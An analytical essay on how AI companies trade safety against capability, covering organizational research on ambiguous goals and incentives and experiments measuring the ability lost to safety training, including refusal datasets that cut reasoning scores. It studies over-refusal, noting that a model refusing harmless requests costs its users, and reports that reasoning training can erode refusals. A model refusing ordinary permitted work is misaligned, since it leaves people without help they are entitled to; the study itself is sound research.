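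### Where the two views part

Few people who stress the overlap between safety and capability would deny that the supply of chips is limited, and Carlsmith does not deny that strong models can help safety research. The two sides disagree mainly about three questions.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If safety reduces performance only slightly, they maintain high safety standards even when rivals are close behind. If it reduces performance a lot, which the paper considers more likely, close competition leads them to lower those standards, and subsidies that help weaker developers catch up make this worse. A government that wrongly believed there was no tradeoff could therefore choose a harmful policy.

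Customers lose out when a model refuses a harmless request, and investors lose money when a company delays a release. The company recovers some of that money if buyers reward safety. Otherwise it bears the cost alone, while its rivals and the public share the benefit. Delays also harm patients. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. When a company doesn't slow down, the public bears most of the risk, and no company's profits reflect that.

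**Does the tradeoff grow as systems become more capable?** Anthropic's early results with small and large models suggest that at least one part of it, the ability lost to safety training, shrinks. A commenter on the tradeoff essay suspected that the danger as a whole grows. In the commenter's view, essentially every agent is safe below some level of capability, probably not far above that of an average person, and more and more agents are unsafe above that level. Gan makes a similar assumption, placing three quarters of the danger in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. If the commenter is right, a developer could measure no tradeoff in any model it has released so far and still face a large one with the next.

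## The view that leaving priorities unstated is useful

People on both sides of that debate want AI companies to say how safety and capability relate. Some scholars of organizations think a company may do better by leaving the matter vague, whether or not a tradeoff exists. They argue that people who would never agree on a ranking of goals can still work together, as long as nobody makes them write one down.

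### Strategic ambiguity

The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg made this case in a 1984 paper on what he called strategic ambiguity. He objected to colleagues who treated clarity as the test of good communication. People at work have several goals that often conflict. *The co-presence of clarity and ambiguity in strategic corporate communication* quotes him as writing that they try "to satisfy rather than to maximize" any one of them. A vague statement of goals gives them room to do that.

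Eisenberg's first claim was that ambiguity allows "unified diversity." Suppose an AI company's mission is to build AI that benefits everyone. One researcher joined to help cure diseases and wants to release models quickly. Another joined to prevent a disaster and would be glad to wait a year. Both can accept the mission, but if the company announced how much extra risk it would take for a six-month lead, one of them might quit.

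He also argued that ambiguity makes it easier for an organization to change. A company that has promised to run five particular tests before every release can't replace two that become useless without breaking its word, whereas one that promised "rigorous testing" can. But the vaguer promise also allows a company to drop a useful test because it takes too long, and outsiders may not notice.

Finally, Eisenberg claimed that ambiguity reinforces what people already think of a speaker and "preserves privileged positions." Employees who trust their chief executive will read a vague statement generously. Ambiguity mainly helps whoever is in charge, since nobody can catch an executive violating a ranking of priorities that he never announced. It also spares executives the public anger that explicit tradeoffs can provoke.

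The evidence for these benefits comes largely from case studies. *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change* examined New Zealand's main science-funding agency during a period of upheaval, and argued that ambiguity can help an agency manage competing demands and encourage outsiders to respond in varied, creative ways. A single case can't show whether a clearer agency would have done worse. Research summarized in the Institute for Public Relations' *Ambiguous Communication* found that employees responded less creatively. They interpreted ambiguous messages the way their managers told them to, and although they knew the messages caused problems, they persuaded themselves that this was natural.

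Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) define strategic ambiguity as ambiguity in how an organization communicates its goals. By this definition, an AI company can be strategically ambiguous even when its managers know exactly which goal comes first. Staff then learn the priority from their managers, while customers and regulators have only the vague version. The company has made a decision without disclosing it, and the researchers in the earlier example have much less freedom than the mission seems to allow.

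Defenders of vagueness can also point to the dangers of precise goals. *Goals Gone Wild* (2009) acknowledged many studies finding that people perform better with specific, challenging goals than when told to do their best, but argued that the same features often make goals backfire. An AI company that promised to halve its model's harmful answers might do so by making the model refuse more harmless requests. This is a good argument against a crude target, but a company can state a priority without setting a target. It could say that no model will go on sale until outside testers have finished their work, even if a rival launches first.

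### One goal at a time

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described how companies get by without ranking their goals. They saw a firm as a set of coalitions, such as a sales department that wants more sales and a factory that wants steady production. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009) summarizes three ways such a firm copes with the conflict. The firm can let departments make their own decisions, use spare resources to keep each coalition content, or attend to conflicting goals at different times.

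Ethiraj and Levinthal use Komatsu, a Japanese maker of earth-moving equipment, as an example of attending to goals in turn. In the early 1960s its chief executive, Ryoichi Kawai, concentrated on quality to compete with Caterpillar. He focused on cutting costs from 1965 to 1970, then on expanding abroad, and on costs again in the late 1970s. In the early 1980s the company turned to widening its product range. Kawai never had to set a general rule for trading quality against cost. But he told his staff which goal they were pursuing at any given time, so Komatsu is a poor example of leaving priorities unstated.

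An AI company could work in a similar way, spending nine months making a model more capable and the next three making it safer. But if the first stage runs late, the safety team may get only the time left before the launch date. The approach also works only if the neglected goal can wait. A manufacturer whose costs have risen can cut them later, but an AI company can't undo a catastrophe by focusing on safety the following year. If Gan is right that most of the danger comes in the last few months of an AI takeoff, a company that left safety until the end would be taking an especially large risk.

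A company with idle chips can give its safety and capability researchers everything they ask for, but when chips run short, someone has to choose between the two groups.

### Goal ambiguity in US federal agencies

Until the 2000s, writers on government often complained that public agencies had vague goals, but few measured the vagueness. *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies* (Chun and Rainey, 2005) divided it into four kinds. Mission comprehension ambiguity is how hard an agency's mission statement is to understand. The other three are the room for interpretation in turning the mission into particular actions (directive ambiguity), in judging whether the agency has succeeded (evaluative ambiguity), and in deciding which of several goals comes first (priority ambiguity, the kind most relevant here).

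Chun and Rainey measured priority ambiguity by counting an agency's long-term goals and annual performance targets. They reasoned that a longer list leaves more room to disagree about what matters most. The count is more objective than asking managers whether their goals are clear, but it doesn't directly measure whether anyone has ranked the goals. An agency with twenty goals in strict order would score as more ambiguous than an agency with two unranked goals. An AI company that left only safety and capability unranked would score very low on ambiguity.

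Chun and Rainey then compared their measures with federal employees' ratings of managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and work quality in a 2000 government survey. After controlling for many other differences between agencies, they found that directive and evaluative ambiguity were associated with worse ratings on all four. Priority ambiguity was associated with worse ratings of managerial effectiveness only.

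The evidence against vague goals in general is stronger than the evidence against unranked ones. Agencies seemed to do worst when staff couldn't tell what to do or whether they had done it. The results are also correlations. Chun and Rainey found in an earlier paper that ambiguity was related to the complexity of an agency's policy problem and to the competing demands on the agency. Hard problems could produce both vague goals and unhappy employees, and statistical controls may not fully remove that effect.

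Jung (2009) used the White House budget office's ratings of 767 federal programs rather than employees' opinions. Programs with vaguer targets, deadlines and measures of success got lower scores, and this vagueness predicted the scores more consistently than program size, budget growth or politics did. Part of the link may come from the scoring method, since the budget office also graded programs on their planning, and vague targets are a sign of poor planning. But Jung found some of the strongest links in the ratings of results. None of his three measures of vagueness covered whether a program had ranked its goals.

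### A simulation of too many goals

The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2001 that telling managers to maximize several things at once leaves them no way to make a reasoned decision. Yet large firms commonly track fifty or sixty top-level measures. Ethiraj and Levinthal built a computer simulation to find out how an organization with many goals could function.

Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulated firm makes 24 decisions, each with two options. Each option has a random score between 0 and 1 for every goal, and the firm's performance on a goal is the average of its scores. In each of 250 rounds, the firm considers changing one decision. It makes the change only if performance improves on at least one goal and falls on none. They assumed that managers can't add up gains and losses on different goals, citing research in which people struggled to do this even with categories of their own spending.

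With one goal, performance rose from about 0.50 to 0.66. With two it reached only 0.58, and with eight it didn't improve. These numbers can be checked by hand in the simplest version, where no decision affects the results of another. A random score averages 0.50, and the better of two random scores averages 0.67. With one goal, the firm eventually finds the better option for every decision, so it averages 0.67. With two goals, one option is better on both for only half the decisions. The firm keeps whatever it started with for the other half, so its average is halfway between 0.67 and 0.50. With eight goals, one option is better on all eight for only 1 decision in 128, so a firm with 24 decisions will usually change nothing.

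A company that really believed safety and capability never conflict might adopt the same rule, accepting only changes that improve one without harming the other. In the earlier example of three settings, it would move from A to B, which is better on both counts. But if it started at C, it would stay there because moving to B would lower capability by 8 points, and it would not weigh that loss against the 20-point gain in safety.

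Ethiraj and Levinthal tested three alternatives to having a firm pursue every goal at once. The firm could pursue one goal and ignore the rest, give each of its four departments different goals, or pursue one goal at a time and switch at intervals. All three worked better than pursuing every goal at once, and with four goals they worked about equally well. With eight goals, dividing them among departments worked best. Performance fell sharply whenever the firm switched goals, as it did worse on its previous goal.

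This is the strongest support here for pursuing fewer goals, but it applies less to a choice between two. If the firm ignores one of two unrelated goals, simple arithmetic gives 0.67 for the pursued goal and 0.50 for the ignored one. The average is 0.58, the same as when the firm pursues both. Ignoring a goal raises the average only when there are more than two goals or when decisions affect one another. The average also lets a gain on one goal offset a loss on another, which few people would accept if the second goal were preventing a catastrophe.

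The results also depend on how the goals are related. Pursuing a single goal works best when success on it tends to help the others, but when success tends to hurt them, the other goals get worse and switching between goals does better. A company that wants to concentrate on capability and let safety follow therefore needs to know whether gains in capability tend to help or hurt safety.

Ethiraj and Levinthal concluded that managers can help by giving staff an incomplete list of goals. This differs from leaving priorities unstated, because in all three strategies the staff know which goal to pursue. Ethiraj and Levinthal also acknowledged that the problem would be trivial if managers could put every goal on a single scale. In the example of three settings, a manager who counted a point of safety as worth a point of capability would move from C to B immediately.

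### Paying for what a company can measure

Even if a company never ranks its goals, its staff may infer a ranking from what it rewards. The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), using teachers as an example. If a school pays teachers according to students' test scores, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't measure. Critics of such schemes said a fixed salary would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if teachers respond strongly to money and the tests accurately measure what they cover.

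Suppose an engineer at an AI company has ten hours to divide between improving the model's benchmark scores, which anyone can see, and looking for hidden flaws, which is hard to measure. She likes both tasks but tires of each. The first hour of either is worth $100 to her in satisfaction, the second $90, and so on down to $10 for the tenth. Without a bonus, she spends five hours on each.

The company now pays her $40 for each hour's worth of benchmark improvement. A sixth hour on benchmarks brings her $90, made up of $50 of satisfaction and the $40 bonus, while her fifth hour of safety work brings only $60. She moves that hour to benchmarks, and then one more. She stops at seven hours on benchmarks and three on safety, because an eighth benchmark hour would bring $70 and her third safety hour is worth $80.

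Suppose the value of her work to the company is her benchmark hours multiplied by her safety hours. As in one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, the whole job is then worthless if the worker completely neglects the part that is hard to measure.

| Bonus per benchmark hour | Benchmark hours | Safety hours | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $40 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| $100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

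The bonus made benchmarks the priority, even though nobody told the engineer that they matter more and her manager may sincerely believe that both tasks matter equally. Praise and promotion could have the same effect if they depend on results that managers can easily see.

If the company removed the bonus, she would go back to five hours on each task, since she likes the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why so many employees receive fixed salaries. But a fixed salary gives no one a reason to work harder than they already want to.

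Or the company could pay $40 for each hour's worth of safety work too, which also brings her back to five and five. But it would need to measure that work, and a poor measure makes her pay depend on luck. In the model, the cost of that risk is:

½ r b² σ²

Here r is how strongly she dislikes risk, b is the bonus and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. If r is 0.01, the risk costs her $8 when the measure is typically off by one hour and $72 when it is typically off by three. The company has to compensate her for this or she may leave. If the measure is unrelated to the quality of her work, the bonus won't move any of her hours back to safety work.

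A measure that looks accurate can also encourage bad decisions. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how the food company H. J. Heinz paid bonuses to division managers only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, which hurt the company as a whole. An AI safety team that gets a bonus for each flaw it finds might look for many small flaws and neglect a serious one. Tetlock and Mellers, writing about intelligence analysts, note that an organization can instead judge people by how carefully they work. This suits safety research, because a year without a disaster is weak evidence that the team did its job. But they warn that such systems can turn into rituals meant to satisfy critics.

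A company can also set limits. If a rule capped benchmark work at five hours, safety work would be the engineer's best use of the remaining time, whatever the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers should restrict competing activities most when they can't easily measure the work they want. A rule against selling a model before its safety review is complete would work similarly, because staff couldn't get the reward by skipping the review.

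Finally, the company can split the job. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer with two workers should give one the tasks easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the tasks hardest to measure, with weak ones. If two engineers each spent five hours on benchmarks and five on safety, one can now spend ten hours on benchmarks and the other ten on safety. The totals stay the same and the company can keep its bonus. Engineers no longer have to divide their time between the two, but someone still has to make the tradeoff when deciding how many people to hire for each job.

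Ethiraj and Levinthal objected that one decision often affects several goals, which makes it hard to split jobs this way. For example, training a model on human feedback can make it both safer and more useful. A company can more easily assign the search for hidden aims in a finished model separately. McCombs School of Business's *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* similarly advises companies with both a commercial and a social purpose to keep an activity whole when it serves both, and to create specialized units when the purposes require separate activities and different skills.

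The engineer's own values matter too. If each hour of safety work gave her satisfaction worth an extra $40, she would divide her time equally despite the bonus. A company that hires people who care deeply about safety can therefore leave more of its priorities unstated. This depends on those people staying and on their managers not raising the bonus.

### A duty to balance

Some AI companies have a legal duty to pursue more than one goal. The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose along with the owners' interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. In the preliminary prospectus in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing required before selling shares to the public, Anthropic explains that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and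 its public benefit purpose. That purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" so that people everywhere gain from it over the long run.

The wording is a good example of unified diversity. Someone who wants to build advanced AI quickly can stress "development", and someone who wants to wait can stress "responsible." The duty to balance also leaves room for disagreement, because it doesn't specify how much of one interest directors should give up for another.

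Suppose that in March the board accepts a delay that costs stockholders $500 million and lowers the chance of a serious accident by 1 percentage point. In June it rejects a delay that would lower the chance by the same amount for only $300 million. If the company had published a rate of $400 million per percentage point, both decisions would break it. If the directors had only a duty to balance, they could defend both, perhaps by saying that a rival had caught up by June or that customers urgently needed the new model. They might be right, and a fixed rate would have stopped them from responding to events. But they could give the same explanation if they had come to care less about accidents, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

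A strict ranking would be easier to check, but its consequences would be harder to accept. If safety always came first, the board would have to agree to any delay, however expensive, that lowered the risk even slightly. Hardly anyone wants a company to behave like that, so some balancing is unavoidable, but the company can still choose how much of it to reveal. It could publish a minimum standard that it won't go below for any amount of money, or explain after each major release what it gave up and why.

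Anthropic has instead tried to control who does the balancing. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. On most other matters that go to stockholders, a company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes. This arrangement may well protect directors from investors who want faster growth, but it doesn't specify how much growth the directors should give up or how the engineer should spend her ten hours.

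### From public agencies to AI companies

Research on government agencies is an imperfect guide to AI companies, but perhaps not because agencies have vaguer goals than businesses, as many people would expect. Chun and Rainey (2009) reported in *Consequences of goal ambiguity in public organizations* that surveys had found no difference in how clear public and private managers considered their organizations' goals. Managers may have different standards of clarity, so this doesn't prove that the goals are equally clear. But it does make it harder to dismiss the research by assuming that companies have clearer goals.

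Ambiguity could also affect managers in similar ways. Pandey (2006) used a national survey of managers in state human service agencies and found that some kinds of political influence made an agency's goals more ambiguous, which left managers less sure what their jobs required. AI companies face pressure from investors, customers and governments, who want different things. A manager who hears from all of them could be just as unsure.

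Profit is a more important difference between agencies and AI companies. An agency that leaves its goals unranked has no sales figures to favor one goal over another. Managers at a company can see how much revenue a new model brings in and how much a delay costs, while the benefit of avoiding an accident is mostly a matter of judgment. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that if a company rewards visible results and leaves its priorities unstated, its staff will shift their effort toward capability. Leaving priorities unstated may therefore be less neutral in an AI company than in an agency.

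Chun and Rainey's measures of performance also have little to do with rare disasters. An AI company could get excellent ratings for management, service, productivity and quality while taking risks that its employees never noticed. Their results support the modest claim that staff work better when they know what to do and how to judge success. The multitask model is more relevant to the danger that unranked goals will lead a company to neglect safety, but it is a theory, and how well it applies depends on what each company rewards and where it sends its chips and staff.

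## What safety training does to a model's abilities

A company's staff have more reason to put off safety training if it makes their model less capable. Researchers can check this by testing a model before and after the training. Some have found that the model improved, while others have found that it lost more than two thirds of its reasoning score. Much of the difference comes from the training method and data.

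### Early measurements

Anthropic's first measurement used a prompt rather than safety training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues put a 4,600-word text before each request, containing 14 invented conversations with a helpful AI assistant. The models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, the usual measure of a model's size. Small models became worse at tasks such as writing code, presumably because the text confused them. Large models did about as well with the text as without it.

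A few months later, OpenAI measured the effect of actual training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. The training made the model worse on some academic tests, which involved answering questions about a passage, choosing the most likely ending to a description and translating French into English. But it made the model better at the work customers wanted done. On customers' requests, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. InstructGPT also invented information about half as often in tasks such as summarizing, where everything in the answer should come from the text supplied.

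The losses looked like forgetting, which happens when a network learns something new and overwrites part of what it learned before. Ouyang and colleagues reduced them by training the model to predict more of its original training text while also training it toward answers that people preferred. This recovered much of the lost ability, and people liked the answers just as much.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found that training on human feedback made small models worse and large ones better. After this training, their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better when given a question with no examples, and equally well when shown a few examples first. Models already trained on code also got better at programming. The company described this as "essentially no cost to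 performance." But Bai and colleagues also measured a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, so a model could keep its test scores and still help its users less.

Researchers outside the two companies looked for less demanding ways to reduce the tax. Lin and colleagues, in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), compared many and found that averaging a model's parameters from before and after training on human feedback worked particularly well. If a parameter was 2 before training and 3 afterward, an equal average would set it to 2.5. Averaging in different proportions in different layers worked even better, because it kept more of the training where it did less damage. On models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, this offered better combinations of alignment and ability, but someone still had to choose how much alignment to give up for more ability.

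### Safety training for reasoning models

By 2025 many developers were building reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made by training a general model from Alibaba's Qwen family to reason. They trained it on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets, going through the examples five times. Every DirectRefusal example has the same brief thought ("I should not answer this question!") followed by a refusal, while SafeChain examples include long reasoning about why a request is harmful before the refusal.

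They tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). They also asked it 1,000 harmful questions and counted how many harmful answers it gave. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
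| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With SafeChain added | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, more than the model had gained from learning to reason. SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points and eliminated only about half of the harmful answers. The SafeChain paper had reported that this training could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues did not find that improvement.

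The size of the safety tax, meaning the capability lost to safety training, depends on which model is the baseline. The SafeChain version is safer and less capable than the reasoning model it was trained from. It is more capable than the original Qwen model but also less safe, because reasoning training added far more harmful answers than SafeChain removed. A company could therefore describe the same model as showing a safety tax or as having traded safety for capability.

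Two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model gave different results with SafeChain. A DeepSeek model's harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent, and it lost only 1 point on GPQA, perhaps because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples. LIMO lost 8 points on GPQA and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent, so its result was a loss on both measures rather than a tradeoff.

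The DeepSeek result suggests that safety examples do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing. Xie, Huang and colleagues tested this idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They had the model restate each safety example in its own words, replaced restatements that rambled or commented on the task with the original examples, and trained the model on the resulting set.

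The model's average reasoning score was 57.8 before safety training. The next table shows its score after training on each of three safety datasets.

| Safety dataset | Original wording | Model's own wording | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% |

Rewording the examples recovered most of the loss on two datasets, and the average safety score on three refusal tests barely changed except with DirectRefusal, where it fell from 99.5 to 96.3 percent. Much of the loss therefore came from the style of the examples rather than the act of refusing. But even the best version scored 9 points below the original model. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, and suggested that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already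 has. If they are right, a developer that trains on a thousand examples may be doing avoidable damage to the model's abilities.

### The same training on two models

The tax also depends on the model. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, built a way to turn the strength of alignment training up or down after it was finished. They added a copy of the network's bottom layer and trained only the copy, using examples of answers that people would find helpful, honest and harmless. The finished model runs each request through both the trained and the untrained path, then blends the results:

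blended score = λ × trained score + (1 − λ) × untrained score

The scores determine which word the model writes next. If training raises a word's score from 3 to 4, a strength (λ) of 1 gives 4, and a strength of 2 gives 5, doubling the change made by training. Zhu and colleagues tested two models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

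| Strength | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | Llama 3.1-8B, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.22 | 57.01 | 56.37 | 54.29 |
| 0.5 | 77.75 | 60.05 | 57.26 | 54.83 |
| 1 | 72.71 | 60.65 | 58.44 | 56.90 |
| 1.5 | 68.99 | 57.92 | 59.59 | 59.98 |
| 2 | 65.50 | 54.74 | 61.05 | 61.07 |

At normal strength, Qwen lost 9.5 points in mathematics while Llama gained 3.6. At double strength, Qwen lost almost 17 points and Llama just over 2. Llama improved in both truthfulness and mathematics up to a strength of 1, but beyond that it became more truthful only by getting worse at mathematics. Qwen got worse at mathematics as it became more truthful at every step. A company that tested only Llama at normal strength could honestly report that there was no tradeoff.

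Llama's 2-point fall on GSM8K could be chance, since it amounts to about 30 of the test's 1,319 problems, but Qwen's loss is much too large for that. Zhu and colleagues describe the decline in reasoning as slight, which fits Llama better than Qwen, and they don't explain why the two models differ. Qwen's general knowledge declined less than its reasoning, with its score on the MMLU test falling by only 2 points at double strength.

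Zhu and colleagues did find the cause of another loss. Qwen's score on the second turn of a conversation dropped from 7.01 out of 10 to 5.58 at double strength. In one example, the model solved a puzzle about colored cars in a parking lot. When the user then asked it to list the car colors from last to first, it ignored the puzzle and listed popular colors for cars. The alignment examples had all been single exchanges, so the researchers repeated the experiment with extra training on longer conversations beforehand. The score then fell only from 7.20 to 7.06. The model had been losing a skill that its alignment data left out, much as InstructGPT had.

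### Keeping safety training away from other abilities

Practice on general tasks reduces forgetting, but the developer has to collect the data and decide how much to use. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the forgetting instead in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, which they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Their four-step method limits safety training to changes that should barely affect the network's performance on general tasks.

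1. Run 1,000 examples of mathematics, code and common sense through the model and record the activity entering each layer. Call this record K.
2. Work out which directions of activity the examples use heavily and which they hardly use. The second group is the null space.
3. Start ordinary safety training. The model writes several answers to a harmful request, a separate program scores them for safety, and the computer calculates how each parameter should change to make the safer answers more likely.
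4. Before applying the change, remove every part of it that lies outside the null space.

If W stands for a layer's parameters and Δ for the change that remains, then ΔK = 0, and so:

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

With the null-space method, safety training doesn't change the layer's output for general examples. Suppose a layer multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 2 and adds the results. General tasks use only the first input, so an input of (1, 0) gives 3. A harmful request has an input of (1, 1) and gives 5, and a higher output makes the model more likely to refuse. Ordinary safety training might raise the two parameters to 4 and 6. The harmful request would then give 10, but general tasks would give 4 instead of 3. The null-space method cancels the change to the first parameter. General tasks still give 3, and the harmful request gives 9, which keeps most of the increase from safety training.

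The method worked well on two real models. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of harmful answers fell from 13.8 to 0.5 percent, while its GSM8K score went from 81.7 to 82.0. A rival method, W-DOOR, reached the same rate on HarmBench but lowered the GSM8K score to 57.9. This 24-point difference at the same measured safety is strong evidence that developers can avoid much of the loss of ability from safety training.

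Developers can't necessarily avoid all loss of ability. The largest loss was 2.9 points, for Llama 3 on a test of following instructions (the paper's text gives a maximum of 2.67). The method also has settings that trade safety against ability. When Niu and colleagues recorded the model's activity on 2,000 general examples instead of 500, the model kept more of its abilities but became less safe, because more recorded activity leaves a smaller null space. Their proof covers only the abilities that the recorded examples use, so a developer that left out legal reasoning, for example, would have no guarantee that the model kept it. The main experiments measured harmful answers and general ability but not over-refusal, so a model could do well on them and still refuse harmless requests.

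*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a less restrictive rule. It trains a model on safety and reasoning together and, at every step, calculates the change to the model that each objective would produce. If the safety change conflicts with the reasoning change, the method removes only the conflicting part. Otherwise, it leaves the safety change alone. For example, suppose the reasoning change points in the direction (1, 0). A safety change of (3, 4) would also help reasoning, so it stays the same. A safety change of (−3, 4) would undo some of the reasoning change, so it becomes (0, 4), and its length shrinks from 5 to 4.

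Sun and colleagues tested their method on models with between 1.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, and report better safety, fewer over-refusals and no loss of general reasoning. This is one of the few academic methods tested at close to commercial size. Their guarantee that safety updates never harm reasoning is approximate, because it ignores effects that are tiny in one step but could add up over many. To preserve more of the safety change, they also keep the reasoning examples that conflict with it least, which may leave the abilities most at risk poorly protected.

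### The geometry of the tax

Young's theory, in which the angle between safety and an ability determines how they trade off, could explain why the tax varies so much. He also defines a tax rate, τ:

τ = ‖P v‖²

Here v is an arrow of length 1 pointing in the safety direction, and P v is the shadow it casts on the capability subspace, the set of directions that affect the model's abilities. The tax rate is the square of the shadow's length. If there is a single ability, at an angle α to the safety direction, the shadow has length cos α. At 60 degrees the length is 0.5, so the tax rate is 0.25. At 90 degrees both are zero.

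The most safety that training can add without changing any ability is B√(1 − τ), where B is again the limit on how far training can change the model. With B at 10 and a tax rate of 0.25, this gives the same 8.7 units as the frontier formula. Each further ability that overlaps with safety lowers this maximum. If safety were at 60 degrees to both mathematics and coding, and those two were at right angles to each other, the tax rate would be 0.5 and the developer could add only about 7.1 units.

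"Tax rate" is a misleading name, because squaring removes the difference between helping and hurting ability. Angles of 60 and 120 degrees both give a tax rate of 0.25. Suppose a developer pushes for as much safety as possible and ignores ability. The model gains 10 units of safety at either angle, but it also gains 5 units of ability at 60 degrees and loses 5 at 120 degrees. A developer that measured only the tax rate couldn't tell whether making the model safer would improve or reduce its ability.

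At 120 degrees, the first 8.7 units of safety can be gained without losing any ability, but gaining the last 1.3 reduces ability by 5 units. Someone who stopped at 8.7 would say that safety requires no loss of ability, even though gaining the rest requires a large one. At 60 degrees, a developer using the null-space method would stop at 8.7 units because the method rules out any change in ability, including improvements. The developer would forgo the last 1.3 units of safety and the 5 units of ability that come with them. Sun and colleagues' rule would allow both gains.

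The theory also shows a limit of averaging. If full safety training at 120 degrees adds 10 units of safety and removes 5 of ability, an equal average of the old and new models adds 5 units of safety and removes 2.5 of ability. According to Young's formula, a better method could have added about 9.6 units of safety for the same loss of ability.

Young predicts that the part of the tax rate that comes from crowding is roughly the number of unrelated abilities divided by the model's width. Width is the number of dimensions the model has for representing information. Fifty abilities would add 0.05 in a model 1,000 dimensions wide, but only 0.005 in a model 10,000 wide. This would fit Anthropic's finding that the tax appeared in small models but not in large ones. But if the wider model had 500 such abilities, crowding would again add 0.05. Young suggests that laboratories plot the tax on each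 task against model width. If the tax on a task keeps shrinking as width grows, larger models will eventually solve the problem. If it levels off, the tradeoff is built into the data.

Besides the assumption about directions, the theory requires changes small enough that their effects are proportional to their size. The main formulas also treat every direction as equally easy to change and describe one layer at a time. Real safety training may violate any of these assumptions, especially when it is as heavy-handed as DirectRefusal.

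### Reasoning training can weaken safety

Training a model to reason can also make it forget its safety training. In the experiment on s1.1-32B, learning to reason raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 percent, although nobody had tried to make the model less safe. The DeepSeek model and LIMO also became more harmful. Among the three, models with higher GPQA scores gave more harmful answers, but three models built on the same original are too few to establish a rule.

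Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found that certain patterns of reasoning can weaken a model's safety, whether the model learns them in training or picks them up while answering. Inside the network, activity related to reasoning and safety became more entangled in the neurons that matter most for safety than in other neurons, especially after training on those patterns. Greater entanglement went along with greater forgetting. This is a correlation, but it could explain how a developer might damage safety while working only on reasoning.

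In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers published up to June 2025 and concluded that the leading reasoning models were often at least as vulnerable as other models. Researchers at Huawei got a more encouraging result in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026). They compared 32 models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters, and the three safest were all reasoning models, two from OpenAI and one from Alibaba. The researchers credit the models' ability to reason and reflect on their answers.

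Both findings can be true. A model that reasons can use the extra steps to recognize a harmful request if its developer has trained it to. The models in Huang and colleagues' experiment had learned to reason without that training. The Huawei comparison didn't test the same models before they learned to reason, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of OpenAI's and Alibaba's other safety work. It also found that further training, and training one model on another's answers, may systematically weaken safety.

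A company may have to repeat its safety training whenever it improves a model's reasoning. If it counts only the ability lost in that repeat training, it will blame safety training for the whole tradeoff and overlook how the reasoning training had weakened the model's safety.

### When a safety score measures capability

To measure a tradeoff between safety and capability, researchers need a safety test that measures something other than capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with their general capability, and found that many safety scores rose closely with capability and with the computing power used in training.

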